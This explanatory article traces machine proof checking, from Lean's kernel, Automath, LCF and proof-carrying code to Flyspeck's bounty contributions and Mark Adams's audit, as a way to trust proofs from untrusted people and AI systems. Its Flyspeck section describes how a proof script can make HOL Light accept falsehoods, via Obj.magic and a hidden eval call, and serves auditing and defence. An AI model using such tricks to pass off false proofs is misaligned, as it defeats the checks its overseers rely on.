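# Machine proof checking as a basis for trusting work by untrusted people and AI systems

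## What a proof assistant checks and who has to be trusted

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks the proofs step by step. Examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check long or delicate arguments, and engineers use them to prove that a program does what it should. Journal articles skip steps that the author expects an expert to fill in, but according to Lean's textbook, the author of a machine-checked proof must justify every inference and every line of calculation from earlier results, and ultimately from the axioms and rules of the logic.

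Most of a proof assistant exists to help users write proofs. A small part, the kernel, checks whether a finished proof is valid. The kernel receives a statement and a proof but no information about who wrote them, so its result is the same for a famous professor, an anonymous volunteer and an AI system. A project can therefore accept work from an untrusted author, meaning a person or AI system whose honesty and competence the checking procedure does not rely on. The project still relies on other things and needs to know what they are.

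Leonardo de Moura started the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its first official release came in June 2014, according to the history in Lean's manual. Like Lean, Rocq has a kernel that checks the proofs the rest of the system helps users build, according to the *Core language* chapter of its manual.

### One small proof, step by step

Lean gives every expression a type. The type of 3 is the natural numbers, and if x is a natural number, then so is `x + 0`, an example from Lean's *Dependent Type Theory*. Programmers use types to prevent mix-ups, such as passing text to a function that expects a number.

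Lean also uses type checking for logic. A statement is a type whose elements are its proofs. To prove a statement p, an author writes an expression of type p, so checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* relates this to the Curry-Howard correspondence, the observation that the rules for building logical arguments match the rules for building functions. Under this correspondence, "p implies q" is the type of functions that take a proof of p and return a proof of q.

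Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that every statement implies itself:

```
theorem same (p : Prop) : p → p := fun h => h
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, so `(p : Prop)` means that p can be any statement. The part before `:=` gives the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant, together with the definitions it uses. The part after `:=` is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of p and returns h.

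Lean first expands this into a fully explicit object, the proof term, which here is `fun (p : Prop) (h : p) => h`. The kernel then computes the type of that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write a checker of their own, sets out the rules, and for this term the computation is short:

1. The term opens with `fun (p : Prop)`. The kernel confirms that `Prop` is a type, creates a variable p of that type, and moves inside the function.
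2. Next comes `fun (h : p)`. Since p is a statement, it can serve as a type, so the kernel creates a variable h of type p and moves inside again.
3. Only `h` is left. A variable has whatever type its `fun` declared, so the type here is p.
4. On the way back out, the kernel uses the rule for functions. A function that takes something of type p and returns something of type p has type `p → p`. The outer layer turns this into "for every statement p, p → p".

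Finally, the kernel compares this computed type with the type the author claimed. Every part matches, so the kernel adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything it has accepted so far.

Now give the same proof for a different claim:

```
theorem other (p q : Prop) : p → q := fun h => h
```

The computation runs as before and yields "for all statements p and q, p → p", but the author claimed `p → q`. The left-hand sides match. On the right the kernel has to match p with q, which are different variables that can't be computed any further, so the comparison fails and Lean records no theorem. Declaring h to be a proof of q does not help, because the computed type becomes `q → q` and the mismatch moves to the left. In everyday use the author sees the error before the kernel runs, because Lean has auxiliary type checks outside the kernel, such as the one in *Lean.Meta.Check*. The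 error message has the form "has type … but is expected to have type …".

When a proof assistant rejects a proof term, the statement may still have a valid proof. The general claim above has none, since p might be true and q false. But if p is "n is a multiple of 4" and q is "n is even", then p does imply q, and the author has to find a term that uses the definitions of "multiple of 4" and "even".

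Longer proofs need one more rule, the one for applying a function. Suppose h₁ is a proof of `q → r` and h₂ is a proof of `p → q`. Then `fun h₃ => h₁ (h₂ h₃)` proves `p → r`. The kernel checks that h₂ takes a proof of p and that h₃ is one, so `h₂ h₃` is a proof of q. It checks the application of h₁ in the same way, which gives a proof of r. Logicians call this step modus ponens. When a term mentions an earlier theorem by name, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement in the environment and uses it as the name's type, without rechecking the proof.

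The kernel can unfold definitions and compute values during the final comparison, so it treats `2 + 3` and `5` as the same expression.

### From the author's text to the kernel

Authors seldom write large proofs as explicit terms. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a source file passes through several stages before the kernel receives anything. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros expand abbreviations. The elaborator then translates the result into the kernel's small core language and fills in what the author left out, such as the detail that h is a proof of p in the example above. The core language has no recursive definitions, so the elaborator also rewrites each one in terms of more primitive operations, and in doing so shows that the function always terminates.

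Tactics, which run during elaboration, are programs that search for or build proof steps, so that the author can write "split into cases" or "simplify" and leave the details to the machine. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture, gives a small example from cryptography. A one-time pad encrypts a one-bit message by combining it with a one-bit key, and the theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key returns the original message. One line of tactics proves this by splitting on the values of the message and the key, then computing both sides in each of the four cases. The tactics produce a proof term, which the kernel checks by the same rules as `fun h => h`. The notes also include three proofs, each in a different style, that "p and q" implies "q and p", and all three yield the same term.

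Many mistakes in producing a proof therefore do not harm the result. If a buggy tactic or an AI system's wild guessing produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it and the author loses some time. According to Lean's manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. Freer and Subramanian compare the arrangement to cryptographic protocols in which an untrusted prover supplies a certificate and a verifier checks it.

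If the elaborator mistranslates a proof, the kernel catches the mistake, but if it mistranslates the statement, the kernel may correctly check a proof of something the author never meant to claim. Tactics are also a risk because they are programs that run on the computer of whoever builds the project. Lean's developers warn that a determined attacker can use them to compromise that computer or to slip in theorems that the kernel never checked.

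Exporting the proof reduces the amount of software that has to be trusted. An exporter writes the statement and the proof term to a file, and a separately written program, called an independent checker, checks the file without using Lean's parser, elaborator or tactics. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, even the exporter doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker prints the declarations it has checked and a person can compare them with what the author intended to export.

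### Axioms, libraries and the statement

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The kernel checks that it is well-formed and admits it, and from then on a proof may use it like any theorem. This makes axioms dangerous. If an author adds an axiom that `False` holds, a one-line proof then gives 1 = 0, and the kernel accepts it because the proof follows from the axiom. Lean's *Axioms* states that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others.

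Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom.

Most authors build on existing results instead of starting from bare logic. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Someone can use a result from the library without understanding its proof or having to trust the person who proved it, because the kernel checks that each use fits the result's statement.

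The kernel cannot, however, check that a definition is the intended one, because it has nothing to compare the definition with. A theorem that mentions prime numbers is about whatever the library defines as a prime number. Freer and Subramanian define an odd number as one of the form 2k + 1. If they had typed 3k + 1 by mistake, the kernel would have accepted a proof that 4 is odd, with k = 1, and the proof itself would have contained no error. A person who knows what "odd" means has to notice the mistake. A person also has to notice when a statement omits a condition or is weaker than its title suggests. A formal statement is faithful if it says what the informal claim means, and the kernel cannot check this because it has no data on what people intended.

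These pieces make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to establish the claim. For a Lean theorem it contains:

- The logic itself. If its rules allowed a proof of `False`, every theorem would be worthless. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean as it then stood is consistent provided that a modest strengthening of standard set theory is, a result that Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, reproduces.
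- The kernel, as a program that must implement those rules correctly. Lean's runs to about 8,000 lines of C++ in Freer and Subramanian's estimate, and the design depends on the idea that people can get a small program right more easily than a large one.
- The computer, its operating system, and the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a running program.
- Any axioms that the theorem uses.
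- The formal statement, including each definition it depends on.

What else must be trusted depends on how carefully the proof is checked. In an editor, Lean shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted. According to Lean's developers, that mark is meaningful only if the user also trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries to be honest. Stricter procedures, which use exported proofs and protected machines, remove most of the need for that trust. If the user runs a program that Lean has compiled, the compiler must be trusted too, because the kernel checks statements about the program but not the machine code.

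### Trust and credit

A reader may want a proof to be correct. The reader may also want its author to be honest about who or what produced it, and with whose help, and to understand it well enough to explain why the theorem holds and which ideas might carry over to other problems.

A proof assistant's kernel checks only whether a proof is correct. It receives a theorem as a name, a statement and a proof term, plus some technical information about types, so it accepts a proof that a student copied from a classmate just as it accepted the original. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, and in the words of Lean's textbook, once a proof is complete "we only need to know that the proof exists". An elegant argument and a huge set of machine-generated cases are equally acceptable to the kernel, and neither the author nor the reader has to understand the proof for the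 theorem to count.

Lean's developers use "honest" in a narrower sense. They call a proof attempt honest if it aims at a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if its code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. They put AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. The categories are for deciding how strict a check to run, and an honest proof in this sense can still have a name that misdescribes what it proves.

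Trusting an author means relying on their honesty or competence for something that nobody has checked. Giving a proof credit means accepting the theorem as proved, so that other people may build on it. A project can therefore give a proof full credit without trusting its author, as long as the trusted base is sound. "Credit" can also mean recognition for the person who did the work. That recognition requires a true account of the proof's origin, which has to come from the author's word, the project's records or other evidence outside the proof.

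## The case for a small checker, 1960s to 1990s

Lean's split between untrusted proof writing and a trusted kernel comes from two older systems. N. G. de Bruijn, a mathematician in Eindhoven, began work on Automath around 1967, and Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh announced Edinburgh LCF in 1975. Both systems can accept a proof without any information about its author, but they do so in different ways, which affects what a reader has to trust.

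### Automath: a proof as a complete text

De Bruijn wanted a fully formal language that stayed fairly close to the way mathematicians write, according to Dechesne and Nederpelt's *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*. They credit his project, Automath, with the first proof checker that ran on a computer. Users write definitions, statements and proofs in Automath in enough detail for a program to check every step. Like Lean, Automath treats a statement as the collection of its proofs, so its checking works on the same principle as the check of `fun h => h` described earlier.

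The project's main test was a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. *About Automath* records that the team completed the test despite weak computers and almost no supporting software.

An Automath text contains the whole proof, so anyone who knows the rules of the language can write another checker for it. Freek Wiedijk wrote a small, fast one in C for two versions of the language, available on his page *Automath*. Researchers say that a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check.

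Automath also influenced the logic of later systems. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, trace its ideas into Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's calculus of constructions. Rocq and Lean today use essentially an extended form of that calculus.

### Edinburgh LCF: a theorem as a protected value

Milner had built a proof checker at Stanford in 1972 for a formalism called Logic for Computable Functions, or LCF. According to Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017), users had to enter long runs of obvious steps, and the stored proofs took up too much memory. For Edinburgh LCF, Milner's group created a programming language, ML, in which users could write programs to produce the obvious steps. The new system did not store proofs.

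ML's type system prevents a user's program from labelling a false statement a theorem, even though users can program the system and it keeps no record of the proof steps. A programmer can define a type whose values only a few chosen functions can create, and Milner's group made theorems such a type, called `thm`. In the words of the 1979 manual, which Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) quotes, "only inferences can compute such values".

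A toy version in ML, for a logic whose only connective is "implies", fits in a few lines:

```
datatype form = Var of string | Imp of form * form

abstype thm = Thm of form list * form
with
  fun assume p = Thm ([p], p)
  fun discharge p (Thm (hyps, q)) =
        Thm (List.filter (fn h => h <> p) hyps, Imp (p, q))
  fun mp (Thm (h1, Imp (p, q))) (Thm (h2, r)) =
        if p = r then Thm (h1 @ h2, q) else raise Fail "no match"
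    | mp _ _ = raise Fail "not an implication"
  fun read (Thm (hyps, p)) = (hyps, p)
end
```

A `form` is a statement, either a variable or an implication. A `thm` holds a list of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. The word `abstype` makes the constructor `Thm` private, so only the code between `with` and `end` can use it. That code contains three rules of inference, plus a function `read` that displays a theorem without being able to make one:

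- `assume` says that p follows from the assumption p.
- `discharge` turns a proof of q that assumes p into a proof of "p implies q", and takes p off the list of assumptions.
- `mp` is modus ponens. Given "p implies q" and p, it returns q and pools the assumptions.

These calls prove "p implies r" from "q implies r" and "p implies q", as `fun h₃ => h₁ (h₂ h₃)` does in Lean. The right-hand column gives the value each call returns, with the assumptions to the left of ⊢ and the conclusion to its right.

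```
1  assume (q → r)         [q → r] ⊢ q → r
2  assume (p → q)         [p → q] ⊢ p → q
3  assume p               [p] ⊢ p
4  mp (2) (3)             [p → q, p] ⊢ q
5  mp (1) (4)             [q → r, p → q, p] ⊢ r
6  discharge p (5)        [q → r, p → q] ⊢ p → r
```

After the last call the program can forget lines 1 to 5. It keeps line 6, which is trustworthy because of its type.

Call a `thm` good if its conclusion is true whenever all its assumptions are true. Whatever `assume` returns is good, since its conclusion p is also its assumption. If the input to `discharge` is good, so is the output: when the remaining assumptions are true, q is true if p is, which is what "p implies q" means. If both inputs to `mp` are good and all the pooled assumptions are true, then "p implies q" and p are both true, so q is true. Every `thm` comes from one of these functions, so every `thm` is good. For unrelated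 p and q, "p implies q" is false when p is true and q is false, so no sequence of calls can produce it without assumptions, whoever writes the sequence and whatever their purpose. An author who tries to write `Thm ([], Imp (p, q))` directly gets an error from the ML compiler.

The argument fails if one of the rules contains a mistake. Suppose the programmer had left the test `if p = r` out of `mp`. An author could then legitimately prove "p implies p" and "q implies q" and pass them to `mp`, which would return p with no assumptions. Since p can be any statement, the system could be used to prove anything. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false is called a soundness bug.

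Bugs outside the protected code do much less harm, as with Lean's tactics. In Paulson's example, a bug in the tactic that splits the goal "A and B" into two smaller goals may keep users from getting the theorem they wanted, but a bug in the rule that builds "A and B" from A and B can make the system assert falsehoods.

### What each design keeps and what it trusts

| | Automath | Edinburgh LCF |
|---|---|---|
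| What remains after the check | The whole proof, as a text | The theorem, without its proof |
| What an outsider can do | Run any checker for the language on the text | Run the author's ML code again in LCF |
| Code that must be right | The checker, and the compiler beneath it | The functions that build `thm` values, and ML's compiler and type checker |
| Effect of a bug in a proof-writing tool | The checker rejects a bad text | The author gets an error or a theorem other than the intended one |

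The rest of the trusted base described for Lean applies to both.

The memory LCF saved mattered a great deal on the machines of the 1970s. But a `thm` is meaningful only inside the running program. If a stranger sends a printout showing line 6 above, the recipient learns nothing from it, because anybody can type that line. Lean combines the two designs, with proof terms like Automath's texts and tactics like LCF's.

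### The argument, premise by premise

Both designs rely on an argument that has four premises.

1. **Checking a proof is easier than finding one.** A checker applies fixed rules and does not search. This depends on how the author writes the proof, as Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, shows with the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. A checker that tries to confirm ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by computing ack(100) will never finish. A proof that n − n = 0 for every n is trivial, and the result follows from it at once. The section on the Riemann Hypothesis proof tests this premise on millions of lines.
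2. **The checker is small enough for people to inspect.** HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, in Science News. Not every system has managed this. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, that for a long time anyone who wanted to believe its results would have done better to read all the proofs, since the program was longer. The section on false proofs accepted by kernels in 2026 tests whether inspection finds the bugs.
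3. **Every accepted theorem passes through the checker.** LCF enforces this with types. With Automath, readers can make sure of it by running the checker themselves. The sections on AI-written proofs and on false proofs accepted by kernels describe attempts to get around it.
4. **People can read the formal statement and tell what it means.** The section on whether the formal statement says what was meant deals with this one.

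If all four premises hold, it does not matter for correctness who wrote a proof. Every accepted theorem has a proof that the checker passed, people have good reason to believe that the checker passes only valid proofs, and they can read what was proved. The procedure is practical because checking takes little effort. None of the premises depends on the author, so a dishonest or incompetent author can submit any number of bad proofs without making much work for anyone else.

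In 1991 de Bruijn wrote that referees of a paper with a computer-checked proof "need not bother about correctness" and can consider whether the paper is interesting and new. Bernstein (2025) quotes this remark with approval in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*. By 1996 researchers had extended the argument to programs from strangers, under the name proof-carrying code.

### The objection of 1979

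The best-known attack on this programme was *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). The three computer scientists predicted that program verification, the use of formal proof to show that software meets its specification, was bound to fail.

De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The author of a proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and if it survives all this they consider it true. A written proof does little on its own to establish that a theorem is true. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group who reached contradictory results about the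 same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The American result was favoured only after a third group's proof agreed with it.

In their view formal verifications can't go through any such process, because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will read them for pleasure or explain them informally to others. A reader therefore believes a verification "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all. The dispute with de Bruijn and Milner is over whether understanding a checker can stand in for understanding the proofs it accepts.

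The paper makes further objections that don't depend on this one:

- Some simple statements have only impossibly long formal proofs. Albert Meyer had calculated that a computer able to decide a simple class of formulas of up to a thousand bits would have to fill the observable universe.
- Somebody has to translate an informal requirement into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step.
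- Real specifications are huge and irregular. The payroll of the French National Railroad involved more than 3,000 pay rates.
- Programs change constantly, and the authors saw no reason to think that a verification would carry over to a program that differed by one line.

### The replies

Many readers were delighted with the paper. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, congratulated the journal, and Pomerantz, a business manager, was grateful to learn why he need not look for correctness proofs of his company's programs. Others disagreed at length. Edsger Dijkstra had already answered an earlier conference version in a hostile note, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*.

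The objection about length was the weakest. Dijkstra replied that it doesn't matter if some statements have only enormous proofs, since mathematicians look for theorems that have short ones. In a letter, W. D. Maurer calculated that a computer could check the 1,907 pages of formulas in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours, assuming 35 lines a page, 100,000 instructions a line and a million instructions a second. He estimated that formalising an ordinary proof makes it perhaps ten or a hundred times longer, provided that the author may use known results. Meyer's imaginary computer has to decide every formula in its class, whereas a checker only has to follow a proof that somebody has already found.

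Maurer compared the unreadable verification to the output of a compiler. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, he wrote, but people trust the compiler anyway. De Millo and colleagues replied that they saw no objective evidence that verification raised confidence as effectively as ordinary testing, and that the testimonials all came from verifiers. That was a fair complaint in 1979, when nobody had verified a working system of any size. But they were wrong to claim that verifying one was impossible in principle. *50 years of proof assistants* describes the verified operating system kernel seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert.

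Maurer also denied that each change to a program requires proving the whole program again. A program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program, and a careful change to one part leaves most of the other proofs valid.

Leslie Lamport asked for less in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He wrote that a program without any demonstration of its correctness is like a conjecture, and that journals should ask for the sort of argument that mathematicians give one another. In a later note on the letter, he explained that he had mainly wanted to change the publisher's policy on algorithms, which set rules for comments and indentation but did not ask for any argument that the code worked. He thought that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions from them.

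The two sides disagreed less about specifications than their tone suggests. Joshua Turner wrote that a machine-readable specification is a kind of program and just as prone to error, so a verifier can only show that two encodings agree. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, considered errors in specifications far more serious than bugs. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent of maintenance time, while enhancements for users took 40 percent. Maurer, the keenest defender of verification, agreed that one can prove that a program meets its specification but has "no way of proving what users want". This is premise 4 applied to software, and nobody in 1979 had an answer to it.

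Harvey Abramson asked why anyone would believe a verifier that had approved itself, and, if another program had approved it, who would check that program. De Millo and colleagues conceded that the point was technically correct but did not think it made verification meaningless. A small checker partly answers Abramson, because the chain of programs checking programs can end with one that people have read.

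The social process that De Millo and colleagues describe has its own weaknesses. In 1970 Noel Baker published a proof in complex dynamics, the study of repeatedly applied functions. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Julien Duval noticed a flaw in it about half a century later. Other mathematicians had meanwhile used the theorem and adapted its method, and some of their results are open questions again. In the same article the algebraist Efim Zelmanov defends a version of the 1979 view. If a computer reported that a proof was correct but he could see no big ideas in it, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as if there had been no report. He wants to understand why the theorem holds, and machine checking isn't meant to provide that understanding. The question of whether people should believe proofs they haven't understood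 came up again in 2026, after kernels accepted false ones.

### Pollack's two questions

Robert Pollack responded to the 1979 objection. He agreed that mathematical proofs earn belief only through the mathematical community, but he completely disagreed that formal proofs can't earn it that way, arguing that members of the community can check them independently.

Suppose, he wrote, that someone hands over computer files and claims they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient should separate two questions.

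A machine can check whether a formal proof is valid. An independent checker is enough for this, and if the checker is simple, a person can read its source code and trust the proof because they understand the checker. Other people can read the same code, write their own checkers and compare results on different machines. Pollack thought it "incredible" that independent platforms would wrongly agree on the same proof. This is his reply to the charge of blind faith in machines, and it seems a good one as long as people actually read the checkers and recheck the proofs.

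No machine can determine whether a formal statement faithfully expresses the intended claim. The reader has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and any assumptions left unproved, but can skip the rest of the files, which may contain thousands of lemmas. The reader relies on a tool, such as Lean's `#print axioms`, to list the assumptions.

Pollack noticed a problem between the two questions. A person reads characters on a screen, but the checker works on an internal data structure. If the software that converts one into the other is wrong, the reader may approve a different statement from the one the checker verified. Pollack therefore wanted every system to have an official notation simple enough to explain formally, even if it also offered users more convenient symbols.

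Pollack did not claim that machine-checked proofs were on quite the same footing as ordinary ones. Even someone who understands the checker completely depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that no one person can understand in full. Engineers can verify those layers too, but that verification is another huge proof, which needs a trusted checker. All of it runs on physical hardware, and what people know about hardware comes from experiment. Pollack considered this unavoidable for proofs that no person could check by hand. His example was Clement Lam's proof that no finite projective plane (a kind of finite geometry) of order 10 exists, which took several thousand hours of supercomputer time. He suggested that such a computer search might be turned into a formal proof that a small checker could handle.

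He looked to shared libraries to address the question of meaning. Mathematicians don't redefine the natural numbers in every paper, and he expected formal mathematics to rely similarly on a common stock of definitions that many people had used and examined. Confidence that a definition has its intended meaning would then grow through use, much as De Millo and colleagues had described for theorems.

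## First tests on work by untrusted people, 1996 to 2016

An operating system can run faster if applications can install small pieces of code inside it. But this code can damage the whole machine, and the applications may come from anyone. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that whoever supplies such code should also supply a formal proof that it is safe. They called the combination proof-carrying code.

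### A program that arrives with a proof

The computer that will run the program, here called the host, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a set of proof rules, a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called the safety predicate, and a precondition that lists what the host guarantees when it starts the program. The producer writes a program, uses the rules to prove its safety predicate, and sends the host the machine code and the proof. The host computes the safety predicate itself from the code it received and checks the proof against that formula. If the proof passes, the host runs the code at full speed without further checks.

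Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table inside the operating system. Each user has an entry made of two 8-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The host starts the program with the address of the tag in r0, one of the processor's registers, so the data word is at address r0 + 8. The precondition has four parts:

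- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value.
- The program may read address r0.
- The program may read address r0 + 8.
- If the tag is not zero, the program may write to address r0 + 8.

Here is their example program in simplified notation. It adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it.

```
1  r1 := r0 + 8
2  r0 := memory[r0 + 8]
3  r2 := memory[r1 - 8]
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6  memory[r1] := r0
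7  stop
```

They made the code slightly awkward on purpose, to show that hand optimisation does not hinder a proof. For instance, it loads the data before it checks the tag, and reuses r0 for something else.

The host computes the safety predicate from the last line backwards. Line 7 needs nothing. Line 6 needs permission to write to r1. Because of the test in line 5, the program needs that permission only if r2 is not zero. Line 4 changes r0, which the condition so far does not mention. Line 3 needs permission to read r1 − 8, and it also fixes what r2 is, namely the value at that address. Line 2 needs permission to read r0 + 8. Finally, line 1 makes r1 equal to r0 + 8, so the complete predicate is:

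```
may read r0 + 8
may read r0 + 8 - 8
if memory[r0 + 8 - 8] is not 0, may write r0 + 8
```

If r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, each of these conditions is one of the host's guarantees. That equation needs a proof too, because arithmetic in a 64-bit register wraps around. The rule for it applies only if r0 initially held a valid register value, so the precondition guarantees this.

Suppose someone deletes line 5 while the program is being sent to the host. The last condition loses its "if" and now requires that writing to r0 + 8 always be permitted. The precondition does not imply that, so the old proof no longer works and the attacker cannot construct a new one. If someone instead changes line 4 to add 2, the safety predicate stays the same and the host accepts the altered program with the old proof. Necula and Lee accept this because the altered program still obeys the policy. But the proof covers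 only safety, so a program that fills its own data word with nonsense would also pass.

### What it cost and what the host still trusted

Necula and Lee tested the idea on four packet filters, short programs that decide which incoming network packets an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds on a 175-MHz machine. The host checks each proof only once. The standard method at the time, interpreting each filter and checking every memory access as it ran, was about ten times slower per packet than running the proof-carrying filters. These also ran about 25 percent faster than filters with checks inserted into their machine code. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks.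 The network they sampled carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets would arrive in under half a minute.

Producing a proof is harder than checking it. Necula and Lee's prover, which they admit was a toy, found the filters' proofs in 5 to 10 seconds, though it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. None of the filters contained a loop. For a program with a loop, someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds every time the loop starts again, and Necula and Lee wrote these by hand for a checksum routine of 39 instructions. They regarded automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

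A digital signature takes less work than a proof, but it only establishes where a program came from, and an unsafe program is as easy to sign as a safe one. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

The host does not have to trust the producer, but its trusted base is still considerable. It includes the proof checker (about five pages of C), the proof rules, the precondition, the processor and the procedure that computes the safety predicate. This procedure turned out to be the main weakness. According to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001), one later implementation of it had 23,000 lines of C. If the procedure has a bug, the producer may prove the wrong formula and the host may check the proof against the same wrong formula.

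Appel proposed removing the procedure. Instead, the safety policy would describe, in ordinary logic, what each machine instruction does, and define a safe program as one that never reaches a forbidden step. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built such a system for the Sparc processor in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*. Its trusted base had fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying code system. In the new system, 1,865 lines specify what safety means, and more than half of these describe the effects of the processor's instructions. The checker was so small that a sceptic mostly needed to read the theorem's definitions. Appel and colleagues also warned that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

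### Paying strangers to prove the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 (about 74 percent) of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 300 pages of text and tens of thousands of lines of computer code. After five years the referees had found no error but would only say that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct. In 2003 Hales started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, and the project finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work.

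Hales divided the main text into around 700 lemmas and put a cash bounty on each. Anyone could ask for a lemma. Contributors sent back proof scripts for HOL Light, which Hales ran before adding them to the project. Around ten people had their work accepted. A script could not add axioms and had to store the agreed theorem under an agreed name, but contributors could otherwise write it as they liked, including with their own tactics.

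Mark Adams argued in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that a successful run of such scripts is not enough evidence. He wrote that someone with a financial interest might know of a back door and use it, and that a manager under pressure to finish might be tempted too. He thought an auditor should assume malice, without arguing about how unlikely an honest mistake would be.

HOL Light protects its theorems with a type, as LCF did, but a proof script could get around that protection. Both HOL Light and its proof scripts are written in OCaml, a dialect of ML. OCaml has an undocumented function, `Obj.magic`, that lets a program pass off a value of one type as a value of another. A script could also alter text in memory. Adams shows a five-line script that takes the theorem "true", temporarily changes the name of the constant "true" to "false", derives "false" and then changes the name back.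 The script proves a falsehood and leaves no trace in the system.

As a puzzle for readers, he also printed a fragment of Flyspeck code that proves a lemma in trigonometry, and revealed only later that he had altered it. He had changed an exponent in the lemma from 2 to 4, which made it false, but HOL Light still accepted the proof. An extra line defined a value containing the false formula x⁴ = x², arranged in memory exactly as a theorem would be. In the middle of the proof, he had inserted a call to `eval`, a function that one of Flyspeck's own files already defined using `Obj.magic`. The call turned the value into a theorem that the proof could use. The name `eval` appears more than 30 other times in the project's scripts with unrelated meanings, so an auditor who searched for it could easily have missed the inserted call.

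### The audit

Adams wanted a check that does not require reading the scripts, which are about 450,000 lines long for the main text alone. His procedure has three stages.

1. Run the project as its authors do, and find the final theorem.
2. Run it again in a modified prover that records the basic inferences in files, and replay those files in a different system that the auditor trusts.
3. In the trusted system, examine the display settings, the list of axioms, the final theorem and every definition on which it depends.

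The files contain inference steps but no OCaml code, so a contributor's program never runs in the trusted system. Adams writes that his doctored lemma would already fail in the second stage, because the modified prover would not accept the disguised value as a theorem.

He tried the procedure on the main text of Flyspeck. Running the scripts took 3.5 hours, and recording the inferences took about 7. His trusted system was HOL Zero, a prover that his company distributes and that uses the same logic as HOL Light. It replayed the files in about 6 hours. A bare copy of HOL Light, which he used as a second check, took little more than 30 minutes.

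No axioms had been added, and both systems displayed the same final theorem as the original project. HOL Zero's display settings included many extra declarations about how to read infix symbols, and Adams allowed for them as he read. He then compared the formal statement with Kepler's claim. In everyday notation, the formal statement is that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every radius r of at least 1,

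```
number of points of V within distance r of the origin  ≤  π r³ / √18  +  c r²
```

The points are the centres of spheres of radius 1. Dividing both sides by r³ gives the density on the left and π/√18 + c/r on the right, where c/r vanishes as r grows. This term is needed because the density can be higher than 74 percent in a small container, as when r = 1 and a single sphere fills it.

The definition of "packing" matters just as much. Flyspeck defines it as a set of points in which any two are at least 2 apart, which is right for spheres of radius 1. If someone had typed 3 by mistake, the theorem would still be true, but it would cover only loose arrangements, and a short argument about volumes would prove it. Spheres of radius 1.5 around the same points would not overlap, so their total volume could not exceed the container's, which limits the density of the original spheres to about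 30 percent.

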